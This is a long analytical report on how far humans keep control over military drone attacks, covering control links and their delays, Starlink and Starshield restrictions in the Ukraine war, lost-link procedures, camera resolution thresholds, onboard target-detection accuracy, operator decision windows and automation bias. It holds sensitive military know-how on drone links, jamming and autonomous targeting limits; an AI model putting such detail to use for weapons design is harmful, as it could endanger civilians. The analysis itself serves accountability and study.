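| Low-orbit satellite | 0.003–0.013 s | Depends on the ground network; a tenth of the older link on the Reaper, according to SOFREP |
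| Geostationary satellite | 0.24 s | 0.25–1.0 s one way, according to Thirtyacre |

An FPV drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. Over a geostationary link with a round-trip delay of one second, it would travel 30 metres before the pilot's correction took effect. Pilots would struggle to steer it into a moving truck with that delay, which is one reason satellite control of small drones spread only with low-orbit networks.

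### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable from a spool as it flies. Commands and video travel along the cable as light, so radio jammers cannot disrupt them and hills do not block them. The pilot can keep a sharp picture until impact. Of the links used on small drones, fibre best preserves human control in the last seconds, and it does so without target-recognition software.

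In the summer and autumn of 2025, Russian Molniya drones hit Ukrainian vehicles at an average of 20 to 50 km from the front, according to *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. The institute links these strikes to the drones being fitted with fibre-optic control and target-acquisition systems, but does not say how many used cable at the longest distances.

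The cable adds weight. If it weighs 100 grams per kilometre, 20 km of it weighs 2 kg, which the drone must lift in place of a larger battery or warhead. The cable also has to cover the path flown, not the straight-line distance, so a pilot who circles to take another look at a doubtful target uses up range. It can snag on trees, power lines or the drone's own propellers. If it breaks, the link is lost for the rest of the flight, whereas a radio link may return after a few seconds.

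Russian forces also use "sleeper" drones, which the institute describes as fibre-optic drones that lie in ambush on the ground until a target approaches. Because a drone on the ground does not use its battery to stay airborne, its pilot could watch a road for far longer than a short flight allows, as long as the cable is intact. The pilot could use that time to tell an ambulance from an army truck, but might not.

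### Relays

A relay is a second transmitter, often on another drone, that passes signals between the pilot and the attacking aircraft. For a relay at 1,000 metres, the formula gives a horizon of about 139 km to a 4-metre ground antenna, and the same distance to a drone flying 4 metres above the ground. In principle, the pilot can then reach a low-flying drone more than 270 km away, compared with 16 km directly, though transmitter power usually sets a shorter limit. Because its signal comes from above, the relay also removes most of the radio shadow behind trees and houses.

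Some Russian forces use a mothership, a larger drone that carries short-range FPV drones towards the target. Russian sources claim that some motherships used Ukrainian SIM cards, which would mean that Ukraine's mobile network carried the signal.

In a mesh network, each drone can relay signals for the others. The Institute for the Study of War describes Shahed drones that pass signals along to the operator this way, so a drone without a direct connection can stay under control as long as others nearby still have one. Jamming a single drone is not enough to break such a network, but the network requires many drones in the air at once, all with suitable modems. Ukrainian units have also tried mesh networks and found the equipment expensive and the video often badly delayed, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*.

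### Satellite links on small drones

In 2025 Russia began adding live links to some of its one-way attack drones so that operators could redirect them after launch. A Ukrainian official confirmed in October that troops had recovered a Geran (the Russian version of the Shahed) fitted with a camera and a radio modem. Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, reported that such drones could transmit video from up to 200 km inside Ukraine.

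Russian units then fitted drones with terminals for Starlink, the low-orbit satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, put them on Molniya drones in November 2025, according to a Ukrainian military observer, and by January drones of this type were hitting vehicles on a highway up to 100 km behind the front. Beskrestnov first saw Starlink on the larger BM-35 attack drone on 15 January 2026. Tanno and Tarasova-Markina (2026) wrote in *SpaceX counters Russia’s ‘unauthorized’ use of Starlink to guide drones in Ukraine* that operators could control such drones in real time from inside Russia and that nobody could jam them. The Institute for the Study of War calls them resistant to jamming, which is a safer claim because strong enough interference will defeat any radio receiver.

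These links let a person choose a target during the flight again. On 27 January, Russian drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that six people died, only one of them a serviceman, and that the drone used Starlink. Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, thought that a mesh modem was also possible. On 1 February, Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners and killed at least 12 people. Beskrestnov said that the operators controlled them over a mesh network. Much of this account relies on him alone, but Rubikon's own footage from January also shows a strike on a bus. If these accounts are right, live video and a working link did not protect the passengers and may have made the strikes possible, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates can rarely hit a moving vehicle.

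By 31 January, SpaceX was blocking the Starlink signal to terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, according to The Insider. TechRadar describes the rule as a forced restart after two minutes above that speed. In early February, Ukraine and SpaceX switched to a list of approved terminals and disconnected all others. *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) notes that Ukraine itself depends on a single private company.

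Ukrainian officers soon reported fewer Russian drone attacks in some areas. The Institute for the Study of War also notes that Rubikon stopped publishing the locations of its strikes, although the unit may have other reasons to keep them secret. Russian forces kept using mesh networks to fly Shaheds.

Eight months later, Ukraine's mid-range strike drones ran into the same kind of limit. They used Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On 14 October 2026 they began to lose their connection above 160 km/h. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Until then, special military accounts had exempted Ukrainian terminals from the limit on commercial ones, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). A provider that checks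 each terminal's account and speed can therefore cut one army's link to its drones and leave another's working, without any equipment on the battlefield.

On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment fell 71% below the previous month's average, according to figures from a Ukrainian monitoring project cited in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). The real fall may have been smaller, because much of the video used to confirm hits probably travels over the same link. Full speed returned on 24 October. The limits came back in November, and by the end of the month they applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to two military sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

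Nobody has accepted responsibility. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US government controls Starshield. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that such decisions belong to Musk. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told reporters that SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*), but he did not believe the company's explanation.

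The limits also made the remaining control less predictable. Several drone operators told Mint that the connection sometimes held at higher speeds and sometimes failed at low ones. A Ukrainian corps described breaks of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h, according to TechRadar. A drone at that speed flies 300 to 670 metres during such a break, and the break could use up the whole decision window. The pilot might approve an attack believing there would be time to call it off.

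Ukraine's alternatives also have drawbacks. Mobile networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam, and an Israeli satellite service needs specialists on hand. One Ukrainian company has built a drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just under the cap. Kuragina concludes that the most realistic answer is to combine several kinds of link with more autonomous drones. A company or government that cuts a link to restrain an attacker may therefore encourage the attacker to build weapons that work without an operator.

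### What the aircraft does without a link

When no valid message has arrived for a set time, an aircraft starts a procedure that its designers or operators chose in advance. It does this whether the link is jammed, the radio is dead or the pilot has stopped transmitting, because it can't distinguish between these cases. With a five-second limit, a drone at 30 metres per second flies another 150 metres before it reacts, but a half-second limit may cause it to abandon its mission every time it passes behind a tree.

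| Lost-link behaviour | What is left of the human decision |
|---|---|
| Return to a set place | Intact. No attack happens unless the link comes back and a person orders it |
| Circle or climb to regain the signal | Intact until the fuel or battery runs out, when another procedure must take over |
| Land | Intact, but a live warhead may come down near civilians |
| Self-destruct | The attack on the target ends, but nobody chooses where the explosion and debris land |
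| Continue to fixed coordinates | The launch decision stands, and nobody can correct it |
| Continue against a marked target | The operator's choice stands as it was when the link failed |
| Search for a target of a set type | A person chose the type and the area, but not the object or person hit |

Returning or circling when the link fails suits a Reaper, which has fuel for hours and a runway to go back to. An FPV drone often has only enough battery for one trip and carries a warhead that makes landing dangerous, so its users have more reason to let it continue without the link.

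These procedures differ in how a lost link affects the operator's approval of an attack. If the aircraft returns when the link fails, an attack needs a person's approval until the weapon is released or the dive can no longer be stopped. If it continues, the earlier approval stays valid until somebody cancels it, and the cancellation has to reach the aircraft. Jamming can prevent an attack by the first kind of aircraft, but with the second it can prevent the operator from aborting one. Suppose a pilot marks a truck for the second kind of aircraft, the defenders jam the link, and a school bus then pulls up beside the truck. The pilot can no longer abort the attack to save the children.

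Manufacturers' descriptions can hide this difference. Irina Terekh, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that a system can recognise a target and make the final approach after a prolonged loss of communication. She also said that a human should make the final decision. Both statements can be true only if the human made that decision before the link failed, perhaps long before.

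Designers could limit how long an approval remains valid after the link fails. A drone might continue if the link fails within three seconds of impact, and break off if it fails earlier. At 30 metres per second, that would confine the uncontrolled part of the attack to the last 90 metres. It would also cause more attacks to fail under heavy jamming, where armies most want drones that can continue without a link.

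## What onboard cameras and computers can recognise

A drone that continues its attack after losing the link depends on its own camera and computer to find the target. The pilot depended on the same camera before the link failed. If the target is only four pixels high, the pilot can't identify it, even with a perfect link and plenty of time to decide.

### How many pixels an observer needs

The usual rule of thumb goes back to 1958, when John Johnson of the US Army's night vision laboratory had observers look at military targets through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. As Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001) explain in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*, he also showed them bar patterns at the same contrast as the targets and recorded the finest pattern they could make out. He then worked out how many pairs of light and dark bars would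 fit across the target's critical dimension, usually its smallest. He used the height for a vehicle and the width for a man.

Johnson defined detection as noticing an object of possible military interest, recognition as telling its class, such as tank or truck, and identification as telling one model from another, such as an M60 tank from an M48. An observer can therefore identify a truck in this narrow sense without knowing who is in it.

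In a later version of the criteria, which Leachtenauer reproduces, an observer needs 1.0 line pair for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. A digital image needs at least two pixels per line pair, one for the light bar and one for the dark, so the thresholds are about 2, 8 and 13 pixels. At each threshold, observers succeed only 50% of the time.

The number of pixels across a target is

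n = W × s / (2R × tan(θ/2))

where W is the width of the image in pixels, θ is the camera's angle of view, s is the target's smaller dimension and R is its distance. As an illustration, suppose a small drone has a thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 40° view. A vehicle 2.3 metres high covers about 4 pixels at 500 metres. The table shows how close the drone must be to reach each threshold.

| Task | Line pairs | Pixels | Vehicle 2.3 m high | Person 0.5 m wide |
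|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 2 | about 1,000 m | about 220 m |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 8 | about 250 m | about 55 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | 13 | about 160 m | about 35 m |

At 500 metres, the pilot can probably see that something is there but has much less than a 50% chance of telling a tank from a truck. The chance reaches 50% about eight seconds before impact if the drone is flying at 30 metres per second.

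A large aircraft can carry a stabilised camera with a long lens. If the camera has 1,280 pixels across a 1° view, the same vehicle covers about 21 pixels at 8 km, well above the threshold for identification. A person at that distance covers fewer than 5 pixels, so a crew might be able to identify the model of a truck but not what a person beside it is holding.

At 8 km, the long lens shows a strip of ground only 140 metres wide, so the crew won't see a bus approaching from outside it. A shake of a tenth of a degree moves the picture by 128 pixels, compared with fewer than 2 on the small drone's camera, so the long lens needs a heavy stabilised mount. An FPV pilot also needs a wide view to steer. A small drone therefore usually has to get close to its target before anyone can tell what it is.

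### Where the criteria fall short

A 50% chance of recognising a target is a poor standard for an attack. According to Leachtenauer, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% takes between 1.75 and 3.56 times as many line pairs, depending on the version of the performance curve. In the example, the distance for recognising the vehicle would fall from 250 metres to between 70 and 145 metres.

Johnson also used high-contrast targets. Army researchers later extended his method to thermal cameras, which show differences in temperature. They take the temperature difference between the target and its background, reduce it to account for the intervening air, and look up the finest bar pattern an observer can still see at that difference. If there is haze, or a vehicle has cooled to the temperature of the ground, the observer can see only coarser patterns, even though the number of pixels stays the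 same. Ratches and colleagues report that the model predicted range to within about 20% in the field.

The field trials behind the model produced almost no false alarms, because the researchers told observers to respond only when they were very confident. The curves therefore show how often people recognise a tank, but not how often they mistake a tractor for one, which matters more for preventing a wrong attack. The model also left out observers' training and motivation. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (2015), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that later models added weather and scene content but that researchers had still done little testing of how much observers differ.

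Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed". Johnson's method uses only the finest detail an observer can make out, and leaves out how clearly the camera shows coarser detail. Two cameras can therefore have the same limit even though one gives a much clearer picture. Their replacement metric also accounts for contrast at coarser levels of detail, and they report that it predicts performance better, especially for digital cameras.

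Live video has problems that a pixel count doesn't account for. Compression smears small objects, vibration blurs them, and a weak link drops frames. Movement can help, because a moving dot stands out from a still background. For a small drone in poor conditions, the Johnson distances are probably too long.

### What the onboard computer does

The software on a small drone may use the camera image to detect objects, classify them, follow them from frame to frame, and match the terrain to a map.

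A single neural network usually handles the first two. Developers train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named its category. Given a new image, the network produces boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but makes the software miss more objects.

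Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that such a system compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. The network uses numerical patterns learned from the examples rather than the images themselves, but his point about its limits is fair. It can only choose among the categories in its training, so if these include "truck" but not "ambulance", it may well label an ambulance a truck. Software that picks targets may already be in combat use. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026) reports that wreckage from a strike in July showed that a Russian drone had chosen its own target.

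To follow an object, the software searches each new frame for the box or patch of image that best matches the one from the previous frame. If the object passes behind a tree, the software can lose it and start following a similar object on the other side.

The fourth job, matching terrain, helps a drone navigate when jamming blocks satellite positioning. The drone estimates its position from motion sensors, whose errors build up. An uncorrected heading error of 1° would put it about 3.5 km off course after 200 km. To correct the estimate, the computer matches the camera's view of roads, rivers and buildings below to a stored map. Snow, darkness, open water or heavy destruction can leave few features to match, and a repetitive street plan can produce a convincing match in the wrong place. Irina Terekh of Fire Point told UNN that her company compares the camera's view with a map to make a final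 correction, but she gave no figure for its accuracy. Another expert warned that a drone flying 200 km on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### Weight, power and heat

Neural networks shrink an image in stages, which reduces computation but loses the detail of small objects. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a target 16 pixels square. At the finest level of the paper's design, the network keeps 4 × 4 samples of the target. Where the image's width and height are reduced 32-fold, the whole target takes up less than one sample.

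Many detectors also shrink the image before analysing it. If the software reduces an image from 1,280 pixels wide to 640, a target that was 13 pixels across becomes about 6. The onboard computer gets the image before compression and transmission degrade it, but shrinking it may remove more detail than the radio link would have.

Keeping the detail takes a lot of computation. In *LiG-DETR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) doubled the width and height of the image in an existing detector, which raised the number of calculations per image almost sevenfold and cut the speed from about 52 images a second to 12. Their own method, which magnifies parts of the picture before analysing them, needs about 640 billion calculations per image. It runs at 18 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card that can draw around 350 watts, which may be more than the motors of a small quadcopter use.

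A small drone cannot spare that much power, and it also has to get rid of the heat. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a compact sealed case has little surface to release it. Fans and metal cooling fins add weight. A processor slows down when it gets too hot, so the software may analyse fewer images per second late in a flight on a hot day. A large aircraft has room for better cooling and can run a much larger network.

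### Measured accuracy on small objects

Researchers usually test aerial detectors on VisDrone, a public set of drone images from 14 Chinese cities with ten categories of people and vehicles. According to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), 54% of the labelled objects in VisDrone are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, but only about 5% are smaller than 8 × 8. The 4-pixel vehicle in the example above would be smaller than nearly all of them.

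The standard score for detection software is average precision (AP), from 0 to 100. It combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects the software finds, at every confidence threshold, so an AP of 30 does not mean that the software finds 30% of the objects. AP also penalises slightly misplaced boxes, so it can understate how useful a detector is for steering a drone, where an error of two pixels may not matter.

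Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 37.1 on VisDrone, the best overall result among those they compared. It scored 62.9 on large objects and 27.6 on objects under 32 × 32 pixels. By category, it scored 64.4 on cars, 40.0 on trucks and 34.9 on pedestrians. On a second dataset, AI-TOD-v2, whose objects average 12.7 pixels, it scored 31.8 overall and 22.3 on people.

Those results come from the desktop card. Lei and colleagues, also using a desktop card, tested a network small enough to be plausible on a light drone. It needs 4.2 billion calculations per image, about 150 times fewer than Zhang and colleagues' detector, and scored 6.8 overall on VisDrone and 3.9 on small objects. These figures include the effect of adding a finer level of detail, which raised the small-object score by 31% but increased the calculations by 64% and the memory by 76%.

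In the 139 test images most crowded with small objects, the network correctly found 2,946 objects and missed 10,732, or almost four in five. It also produced 2,521 false detections and 1,399 badly placed boxes. These counts include every detection with a confidence score of at least 5%. A weapon designer would presumably set a much higher threshold, which would remove many of the false detections but also increase the misses. Crowded streets are the hardest case, and a lone vehicle in an open field should be much easier to detect.

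*Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) gives a common definition of a small target in thermal images as one under 9 × 9 pixels, and describes such targets as dim and nearly shapeless. Johnson's 8-pixel threshold for recognition falls within this size, so at the distance where a person has an even chance of naming the type of vehicle, software may have little more than a warm spot to work with.

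Manufacturers seldom publish comparable results for the software in attack drones. Their networks may do better because they are trained to find only a few types of military vehicle, or worse because images of enemy equipment are scarcer than images of Chinese traffic.

### Weather, unfamiliar scenes, camouflage and decoys

Software can lose much of its accuracy when conditions differ from those in its training. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector only on VisDrone images taken in cloudy weather, then tested it in other conditions.

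| Test conditions | Images | AP, all objects | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, as in training | 1,016 | 34.8 | 23.6 |
| Rainy | 45 | 32.4 | 14.6 |
| Dusk | 711 | 30.2 | 18.9 |
| Sunny | 2,201 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Foggy | 734 | 26.7 | 15.3 |
| Night | 1,892 | 22.0 | 9.7 |

The small-object score fell by more than half at night, and it also fell in sunshine. The images show different streets as well as different weather, so weather may not explain the whole drop. Also, 45 images are too few to say much about rain.

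A change of location can reduce recognition accuracy more than bad weather does. When Lei and colleagues ran their network on AU-AIR, another set of drone images, without retraining, it scored about 2 out of 100. Most objects in AU-AIR are larger than those in VisDrone, and each image contains far fewer of them, so the test should have been easier. Retraining on 30% of the new data roughly tripled the score. An army that moves its drones to another front, or keeps using them after the first snow, may need to retrain and retest the software before relying on them.

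A recognition program may report high confidence even when it performs poorly on unfamiliar scenes. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a US Air Force test from 2021. Developers had trained an experimental program on slanted views of a single missile. When they gave it nearly vertical views of several missiles from another sensor, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Today's networks are much better, but a designer who uses the confidence score to decide when a drone may attack still has to show that the score is reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

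People also misidentify objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, an American system that analyses satellite and drone imagery. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven runs on the ground with far more computing power than a small drone has, though the software and training data have probably improved since then.

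Camouflage works against both because it removes the outlines and contrast they rely on. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He did not describe a test, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance. He expects better results in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

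Image noise or sun glinting off the sea can also cause false detections, according to Rheenen's *Detection*, a study from Norway's defence research establishment. Software can guard against this by looking for a group of hot pixels instead of a single one. When Rheenen analysed infrared recordings of a boat sailing away, small groups increased the detection range, but larger ones reduced it because they mixed the boat with the cold water around it.

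A decoy can fool a recognition algorithm that is working as intended. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in a US exercise in 2020, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in satellite images. The inflatable was the intended target, so the algorithm succeeded, but it had also accepted a balloon as a tank. If the copy is good, more pixels might not help an algorithm or a human observer. An observer with enough time might notice that nobody ever gets in or out of the tank, but a network that analyses single frames cannot.

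Software errors also repeat across drones. A thousand drones with the same network will make the same mistake when given the same picture, whereas two pilots may disagree about a blurred shape.

### Category and legal status

A correct label does not settle whether a person or object may lawfully be attacked. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists soldiers, weapons, tanks and aircraft among the things military recognition software can identify. The law of armed conflict protects civilians, soldiers who surrender, and the wounded who have stopped fighting, but a network may correctly label all of them "person". It may also give a truck the same correct label whether it carries shells or bread.

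Developers could add categories such as "person with raised hands", but the camera may not show enough detail. With the thermal camera in the example, an arm 10 cm wide covers two pixels only if it is within about 45 metres. A red cross on an ambulance may hardly show in a thermal image, because the paint is usually about as warm as the metal around it. People who are lying down may be harder to find. VisDrone labels people "pedestrian" if they are standing or walking and "people" if they are in another posture, and Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 34.9 on the first category and 27.5 on the second.

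Sharper images would solve only part of the problem, because legal status often depends on events that a single picture doesn't show. A soldier lying still may be hiding, asleep or badly wounded. Someone who watched him throw away his rifle a minute earlier has information that a network can't get from the current frame alone. A human operator can't get more detail from the same few pixels than the software can, but may know from a briefing that a building is a clinic, or from a radio call that a unit has offered to surrender. An FPV pilot who first sees the target seconds before impact may know none of this.

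Outside information can also be wrong or out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a school in Minab in southern Iran and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building was once part of a neighbouring naval compound. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had set the coordinates using old intelligence that did not reflect the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a note had recorded the school but the military missed it. Matching the terrain to a map could only have confirmed that the missile was heading for its assigned coordinates.

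## Decision time and operator attention

An FPV drone keeps flying toward its target while the pilot works out what the target is. The pilot's decision time depends on the drone's speed, the delay on its link, and two distances.

### Calculating the decision window

For an aircraft that flies straight at its target, the decision window is

t = (Rr − Ra) / v − d

where Rr is the distance at which the operator can recognise the target, Ra is the shortest distance at which an abort still works, v is the aircraft's speed, and d is the total delay (from camera to screen, and from command to response). If the result is zero or negative, the operator can't both recognise the target and stop the attack.

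Suppose an FPV drone flies at 28 metres per second, about 100 km/h, with a total delay of 0.2 seconds. Its pilot can recognise a vehicle at 250 metres and can still turn the drone away at 50 metres. The drone covers the 200 metres in between in 7.1 seconds. Subtracting the delay leaves a decision window of about 7 seconds.

If the same drone drops behind a row of trees and loses its link at 300 metres, the pilot loses control 50 metres before the vehicle becomes recognisable, and so has no time to act on recognising it. If software then steers the drone into an object the pilot marked earlier, the pilot chose that object without being able to tell from the screen what it was.

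The table shows how the result changes with the conditions. It uses the recognition distances of the small thermal camera described earlier.

| Change to the first example | Recognition | Last abort | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 m | 50 m | 6.9 s |
| Delay of 1 second | 250 m | 50 m | 6.1 s |
| Half the speed | 250 m | 50 m | 14.1 s |
| Pilot waits for a 90% chance of recognition | 70–145 m | 50 m | 0.5–3.2 s |
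| Target is a person | 55 m | 50 m | none |
| Link lost at 300 m | 250 m | 300 m | none |
| Link lost at 300 m, camera twice as sharp | 500 m | 300 m | 6.9 s |

A pilot who waits for better than even odds of recognising the vehicle uses up more than half the window. The pilot can't recognise a person until even later, when the drone has almost reached the last point at which they can intervene. A pilot with seven seconds to judge a truck may therefore have no time to judge who is standing beside it.

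A missile fired from a large aircraft takes about 27 seconds to fly 8 km at an average of 300 metres per second. If the satellite link adds 2 seconds of delay, and the missile can't turn far enough away from bystanders in its last 8 seconds, the crew has about 17 seconds in which an abort would help. The crew identified the target before launch, perhaps after hours of watching, so it needs that time only to notice that something has changed, while the FPV pilot may have to recognise the target, decide and act in 7 seconds.

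A second drone can give the FPV pilot a similar advantage. Suppose the operator of a reconnaissance drone circling over the road identifies the truck three minutes before the FPV drone would hit it. The window starts then. If the FPV drone loses its link at 300 metres, the window grows from zero to almost 170 seconds.

This works only if both operators mean the same truck. On a road with two trucks, the FPV pilot may not be able to tell them apart at 300 metres, and a spoken description can go wrong, as the radio exchanges in Uruzgan did. The second drone also can't restore the first one's link, so its operator could not stop the attack if civilians arrived in the last ten seconds.

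### What a person can do in seven seconds

People react fastest when they already know what they are looking for. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced FPV pilots in a racing simulator and found that their steering commands followed their eye movements by 0.22 seconds on average. In an experiment in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, police officers whose guns were already aimed took 0.38 seconds to return fire after a suspect first moved. Participants in *Pulling away from the trigger* took about half a second to decide whether to shoot an armed or unarmed person in a laboratory task.

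An FPV pilot who must suddenly abort is more like a driver who meets an unexpected hazard. Accident reconstruction experts assume 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for braking and 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for steering, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* gives an average of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds between perceiving a hazard and starting to brake. Road designers allow 2.5 seconds to cover slower drivers and surprises. Reaction times vary more when a pedestrian appears suddenly.

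With a window of 7 seconds, a pilot who needs 2.5 seconds to react can break off if a child comes into view during the first 4.4 seconds. The child has to be recognisable on the screen, which may require a sharper camera than the one in the table. The decision is simple because seeing the child is reason enough to break off.

Proportionality is much harder to judge. It means weighing the likely harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Someone has to estimate how many people are in a building, what the warhead would do to them, and how much the target matters to the wider operation. The US Air Force's approval process, described earlier, takes minutes or hours, but an FPV pilot has 7 seconds, which isn't enough time even to gather these facts.

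The pilot can check whether an earlier judgement still applies. A commander might weigh an attack on a truck on the assumption that no civilians are nearby, and tell the pilot to break off if anyone out of uniform comes within 20 metres. The pilot then only has to watch for such people. The quality of the decision depends on how well the commander chose the rule and whether the camera image is clear enough to show a uniform.

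Pressure can also make people use less time than they have. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024) reports an experiment in which military personnel decided whether to shoot at figures on a screen. Unclear images made them slower, less accurate and more inclined to shoot, so they hit more enemies but also more friends. The threat of an electric shock made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but did not change their ability to tell friend from foe.

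### Dividing attention among several aircraft

Armed forces want each operator to handle more aircraft because it saves on staff and training. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out, and a simple estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand its situation and give it new instructions. If an aircraft can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, the fan-out, or the number of aircraft one operator can manage, is 60 / 20 + 1 = 4. The operator spends 20 seconds on one aircraft and the next 60 on the other three, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

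Measured fan-out is often low. *Plan or not* (2014) gives a value of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that could not. In an early study of simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).

The time an operator takes to switch between aircraft matters as much as the number of aircraft they can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, reports that pilots needed about 38 seconds to deal with a problem by taking manual control, including 5 seconds to work out what was happening. Each drone needed some kind of attention about every 263 seconds. If every interaction took 38 seconds, one person could handle about seven drones. Such delays may be acceptable for inspection flights, but the 5 seconds needed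 to understand the situation would alone use up most of an FPV pilot's decision window.

The number of aircraft one operator can supervise also depends on what the operator has to do for each one. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports studies of experienced Israeli operators in a laboratory built like a drone control room. In the first study, five military reservists checked engine and other status readings for five aircraft against a paper list, which took 5 minutes per aircraft. The researchers then displayed all the readings at once and marked abnormal values. This cut the time to 2 minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about 5 seconds. They did equally well with ten aircraft.

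The researchers concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but could manage the missions and cameras of no more than three. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise one operator for 15 aircraft, even though that operator could not judge 15 targets. Teams generally did better than one person with the same number of aircraft, except when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because the effort of coordinating then outweighed the benefit of another operator. The samples were small, and the tasks did not test whether operators would stop a wrong attack.

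### Queues and overlapping attacks

The fan-out formula works only if the aircraft need attention one at a time, at regular intervals. In practice, two may need it at once, and at other times none do. Suppose the neglect and interaction times in the first example still average 60 and 20 seconds but vary randomly, following the exponential distribution that engineers often use for such problems. Each aircraft then waits an average of about 21 seconds for the operator's attention, and the four together do only as much useful work as about 3.2 aircraft that never had to wait.

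Aircraft that are about to attack can't wait that long. Suppose each aircraft in a group starts its 7-second decision window at a random moment within a ten-minute period. The chance that at least two windows overlap is about 13% with four aircraft and about 67% with ten. Timing the aircraft to arrive together, so that the defenders can't deal with them one by one, makes an overlap almost certain.

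Designers can let robots ask for help so that the operator doesn't have to monitor them all. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) warns that a large team can swamp the operator with requests, leaving many robots idle. It proposes letting a robot skip the queue and try to solve the problem itself, at some risk of failure. This makes sense for a robot stuck behind a chair, but an armed drone that skipped the queue for approval would be attacking without it. A drone that can't get its operator's attention could instead circle or turn back, as some aircraft do when they lose their link.

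### Relying on the software's judgement

Software can save time by suggesting what a target is, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe the suggestion. Operators may rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice even when there is good reason to trust it, which is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with and without advice. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to label each one friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training.

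Participants changed their answers in 23% of cases. Among those advised by AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI could make operators more willing to follow its advice, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

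Switching can be reasonable when someone can hardly do the task alone. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the earlier sample aged 25 or under. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. The comparison group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In the trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates were 18.2% for the comparison group and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

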